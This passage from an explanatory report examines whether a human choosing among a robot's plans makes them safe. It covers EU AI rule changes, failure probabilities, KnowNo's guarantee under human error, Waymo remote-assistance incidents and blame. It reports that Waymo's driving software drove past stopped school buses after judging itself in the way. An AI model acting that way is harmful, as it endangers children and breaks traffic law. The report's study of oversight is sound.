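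However, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. On 16 June, the European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The law's recital 42, quoted in EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, exempting machinery from the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

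Pala (2026) reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the remaining high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The National Law Review lists machinery under the later date, which doesn't fit the move to Section B. It also lists medical devices there, so Article 14 may still cover an assistive arm sold as a medical device.

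For other robots, Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* reports that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI-specific safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. The opinion piece opposes the change, but its central complaint seems fair. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's rules on starting, stopping and staying within a defined space will apply to a robot arm, but there will be no direct equivalent of Article 14 until the Commission acts.

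## What does a human choice guarantee about safety?

A person's choice does not prove that a plan is safe, even if they watched a preview before selecting the plan and pressing "go". Inferring safety from that choice relies on at least seven premises, each of which can be false.

### From "a person chose it" to "it is safe"

| Premise | How it can fail at the shelf |
|---|---|
| The menu contains a safe plan | A stack of plates leans on the bottle, so every plan that removes the bottle brings the plates down |
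| The preview is accurate | It shows the gripper clearing the glasses on its way back but leaves out the bottle hanging below it |
| The person can recognise the danger, and does | The animation shows the elbow hitting a lamp, but the phone rings and the person looks away |
| The robot reads the pick correctly | The person says "from the left", meaning their own left, while the robot is facing them |
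| The robot runs the plan that the person saw | It follows the same path at three times the speed, and the bottle swings into a glass |
| Nothing relevant has changed | A cat has jumped onto the shelf |
| The arm follows the plan | The bottle is heavier than the planner assumed, so the arm sags by 2 cm |

If every plan would knock the plates down, a "none of these" button lets the person reject them all and leave the bottle on the shelf. Without the button, they have to pick one of those plans.

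Even if all seven premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because people sometimes see a danger and accept it. Someone in a hurry may accept a 2% chance of breaking their own wine glass, but they can't reasonably accept a 2% chance of injury on behalf of a child standing next to the shelf.

Some assumed probabilities show how quickly small doubts add up. Each one below applies only if everything before it has gone right:

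- The menu contains an acceptable plan: 0.98.
- The person picks an acceptable plan: 0.95.
- The robot reads the pick correctly: 0.99.
- The plan is still valid when the arm starts: 0.98.
- The robot follows the plan: 0.99.

The preview's accuracy is part of the person's 0.95, and the calculation assumes that the robot always runs the plan that the person saw. The probability that everything goes right is

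0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89

Out of 1,000 requests, about 106 go wrong. In 49 of those failures, the menu contains an acceptable plan but the person picks a bad one. No other step causes more than 20 failures. If every step after the pick worked perfectly, the share of requests that go right would rise only from about 89% to 93%.

Some failures in this calculation cause no injury or breakage. The robot may bring the wrong bottle, or the execution gate may reject an outdated plan and leave the arm still. If safety layers and luck prevent damage in 19 failures out of 20, about 5 requests in 1,000 end in damage. A robot that gets ten requests a day would then cause damage about five times in a little over three months.

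### When several things fail together

A manufacturer would probably measure the five success rates in separate tests. Multiplying them gives only a rough estimate of the overall success rate, because separate tests don't show how often failures overlap. The overall rate would be 0.89 if no two failures affected the same request, and 0.95 if the person also chose badly on every request where something else failed.

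Shared causes of failure are much more worrying when one safeguard is supposed to catch another's mistakes. For example, the same noise can garble both a spoken choice and its confirmation, and dim light can hide a glass from both the planner's camera and the person who is supposed to spot the planner's mistake.

Driverless cars have already had trouble of this kind. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed some answers. Hundreds of the cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles,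 according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* (2026).

Help was slow during the power cut because many cars needed it at once. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If one car in ten requested help at the same moment, those 70 agents would have 300 requests to handle. The average response time on an ordinary day would poorly predict how long those cars would wait.

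### KnowNo's guarantee when people make mistakes

KnowNo's Proposition 1 guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the allowed error, but its proof assumes that the person always answers correctly. Ren and colleagues made the same assumption in their experiments, and they suggest accounting for human error in future work.

The robot fails if the prediction set leaves out the correct option, which happens with probability at most ε. It can also fail if it asks for help and the person answers wrongly. If *a* is the ask rate and *h* is the person's accuracy when asked, this happens with probability (1 − *h*) × *a*. The chance that at least one of these things goes wrong can't be greater than the sum of their probabilities, so

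success rate ≥ 1 − ε − (1 − *h*) × *a*

With an allowed error of 0.15, a person who is right 90% of the time and an ask rate of 0.4, the bound is

1 − 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.81

The guarantee has dropped from 85% to 81%. The actual rate is at least 81% and may be higher, because some wrong answers occur on requests where the correct option was already missing.

The loss is larger for a robot that asks more often. KnowNo's kitchen robot asked for help on 67% of requests, so a person who chooses correctly 90% of the time would lower its guarantee from 85% to about 78%. For a task with several steps, *a* becomes the average number of questions per task. The food-sorting robot sorted three items and asked at 58% of steps. If each item takes one step, the robot asks about 1.7 questions per task, and the same person would lower its guarantee from 75% to about 58%.

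A designer might try to make up for this by lowering the allowed error, ε, but the robot then asks more questions. Suppose that cutting ε from 0.15 to 0.05 raises the ask rate from 0.4 to 0.9. The bound then rises from 0.81 to 0.86 for a person who is right 90% of the time, but falls from 0.73 to 0.68 for a person who is right 70% of the time. In this example, lowering ε weakens the guarantee if the person is right less than 80% of the time.

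The person's accuracy is also hard to measure in advance. The robot asks about the requests it finds difficult, so a test on a random sample of requests may overestimate *h*. Accuracy may also fall as the robot asks more questions.

The value of ε can be wrong too. Feliren and colleagues found that coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target, on average, when they drew the calibration and test routes from the same pool, but not in unfamiliar buildings. A robot that moves to a new home could therefore have a less reliable prediction set, and its owner may also be new to its questions.

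### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote agent gave a driverless car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer, and the car acted on it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus travelling west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

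The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

The agent answered a factual question rather than choosing from a menu of plans. The question didn't mention driving past the bus, but the car drove on after the answer. The case is still relevant to selection because it shows how a person's mistake can undo a robot's correct decision, which here was to stop and stay stopped. A menu can do the same harm if the planner's first choice is right and the person picks another plan.

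The question was also poor, because "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. "Are the stop arms out?" would have been clearer, with "can't tell" as a possible answer that keeps the car stopped. A menu with "wait until the bus moves off" and "drive past now" would have shown the agent what the car would do after each choice. That might have prevented the mistake, but the NTSB's account doesn't include the agent's reason for answering "No" or a description of what was on their screen.

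It's also unclear why the software asked the question. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the other cars passing the bus prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. If Shepardson is right, the software asked about a correct stop partly because other drivers were breaking the law.

Waymo says remote assistance is advice that its driving system can use or reject. Senator Markey's office (2026), which investigated remote assistance at seven companies, reports that every company claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice, but adds that the NTSB's investigation "casts doubt on this claim". The Waymo car might still have braked for a child in the road. But drivers have to wait for a school bus because a child may step out too late for anyone to brake, so collision avoidance can't replace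 waiting.

Remote agents can't explain all the school bus incidents. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an earlier fault in the software itself. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses. After a software release dated 20 August 2025, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. The report links 12 citations to this fault but no collisions. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, eight weeks before the agent in Novi answered "No".

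The update does not seem to have solved the problem. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Reuters does not say how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent.

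When the NTSB's account came out, Waymo told reporters that it appreciated the board's work, but its statement, as Shepardson reports it, doesn't explain the agent's answer. CBS News reports in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the NTSB's inquiry could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the findings in early 2027.

Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo cars, which raises the question of how Waymo compares with human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News he was confident that its cars did better around school buses. The safety researcher Koopman roughly calculated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that they did perhaps ten times worse. To settle this, we would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus for both groups. Total violations aren't enough, because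 far more people than robots drive past school buses.

### What choosing is good for

The strongest reason to let a person choose is that their choice settles what they want. If someone picks tea instead of Pepsi, tea is the right drink to bring because they want it. But choosing a plan doesn't make it safe, since whether the gripper hits a glass doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

A person can also supply knowledge that the robot lacks, such as that the bottle on the left is a present for someone else. The person doesn't have to be very reliable for this to help. The KnowNo kitchen robot asked for help on 67% of requests, and correct answers raised its share of correct plans from 62% to 87%. Asking would stop helping if the person got about (0.87 − 0.62) / 0.67 ≈ 37% of those answers wrong.

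The margin for human error is much smaller when a robot is usually right by itself. Suppose a robot produces a correct plan 97% of the time alone and 99% of the time with perfect help, and asks for help on 40% of requests. A person who answers more than 5% of its questions wrong will make the robot less accurate than it is alone. The case for asking is strongest where instructions are ambiguous.

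Asking also creates a pause. While the arm waits for an answer, a child can move away from the shelf, and the person can look at the real glasses instead of the ones on the screen. The pause helps even if the person chooses the plan the robot would have run anyway. In Austin, the car stayed put until the agent answered. If the answer had come after the bus had left, the mistake would have done no harm.

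A pause is less helpful when the waiting robot is in someone's way. School Bus Fleet reported that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car. An arm that waits beside a shelf blocks very little, so a household robot can usually wait much longer than a car.

### Who is responsible for a chosen plan?

After an accident, the robot's log may show that somebody tapped "reach over the glasses". It is then easy to blame that person, although the manufacturer decided which plans they could choose from and what the preview showed.

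The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

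A menu of plans could easily create a moral crumple zone, because it produces a record of a human decision before every accident. The news coverage of the Austin case shows how quickly the nearest person can get the blame. Two days after the NTSB released its preliminary account, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), although the NTSB had not determined a cause.

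The industry's own description of remote assistance suggests that responsibility is shared. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, the self-driving company Aurora cites an industry guideline under which the remote assistant offers information or advice, and the driving system alone determines how to carry it out safely. If so, the company that built the system is at least partly responsible when a car follows bad advice. It can't fairly describe the assistant to a senator as an adviser and then treat them as the driver when something goes wrong.

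But Elish's argument is about people with little control, so it doesn't excuse operators who have plenty. The agent in Novi could presumably have answered "Yes". Waymo tests its agents for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and they must hold driving licences, so recognising a school bus is well within what the job requires. Someone who can never be blamed may also have less reason to look carefully. However, people who expect punishment may hide mistakes that designers need to hear about to fix a bad prompt.

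Blame isn't a fixed amount to divide up, either. An agent can be careless and the company can still be at fault for letting a single careless answer move a car. In general, it seems fair to blame a person for choosing a dangerous plan to the extent that:

- they could have seen the danger, in the preview or in the room;
- they could have rejected every plan without serious cost to themselves;
- they had enough time to look;
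- they knew what the robot would do with their answer.

Someone who sees the gripper pass through a child's hand in the preview and still presses "go" meets all four conditions. A remote operator whose camera missed a glass does not meet the first. A harder case is an owner who has tapped the first option hundreds of times without trouble and taps it again when it is dangerous. The owner bears some of the blame because they could have looked, but the manufacturer shares it because it could have predicted the habit and chose how often the robot would ask.

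Several of these facts are still missing for the agent in Novi. The bus's lights were flashing, but they may not have been clear in the images the agent received. Nobody outside the investigation knows how long the agent had to look, or whether the screen warned them that the car would drive on after a "No".

It would also help to know how many questions agents answer. One wrong answer in a hundred would suggest careless agents or a confusing prompt, while one in a million would suggest that the agents are about as good as people can be and that the car needs a second check. According to School Bus Fleet, all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote operators intervene, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate or a bound like the one for KnowNo.

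Other people made decisions that mattered before the agent saw the question. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, Shepardson reports. Waymo also chose to run the car without anyone inside who could overrule the agent's answer. Senator Markey's office argues that a fully driverless car needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup behind the wheel, which seems right.

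Koopman notes that the NTSB can make separate recommendations to the manufacturer, the regulator and the fleet operator after a single accident. He considers preventing the next accident more important than assigning blame for the last one. The same approach would work for a broken glass at the shelf. The manufacturer could add the bottle to the preview, and the owner could look at the shelf before pressing "go".
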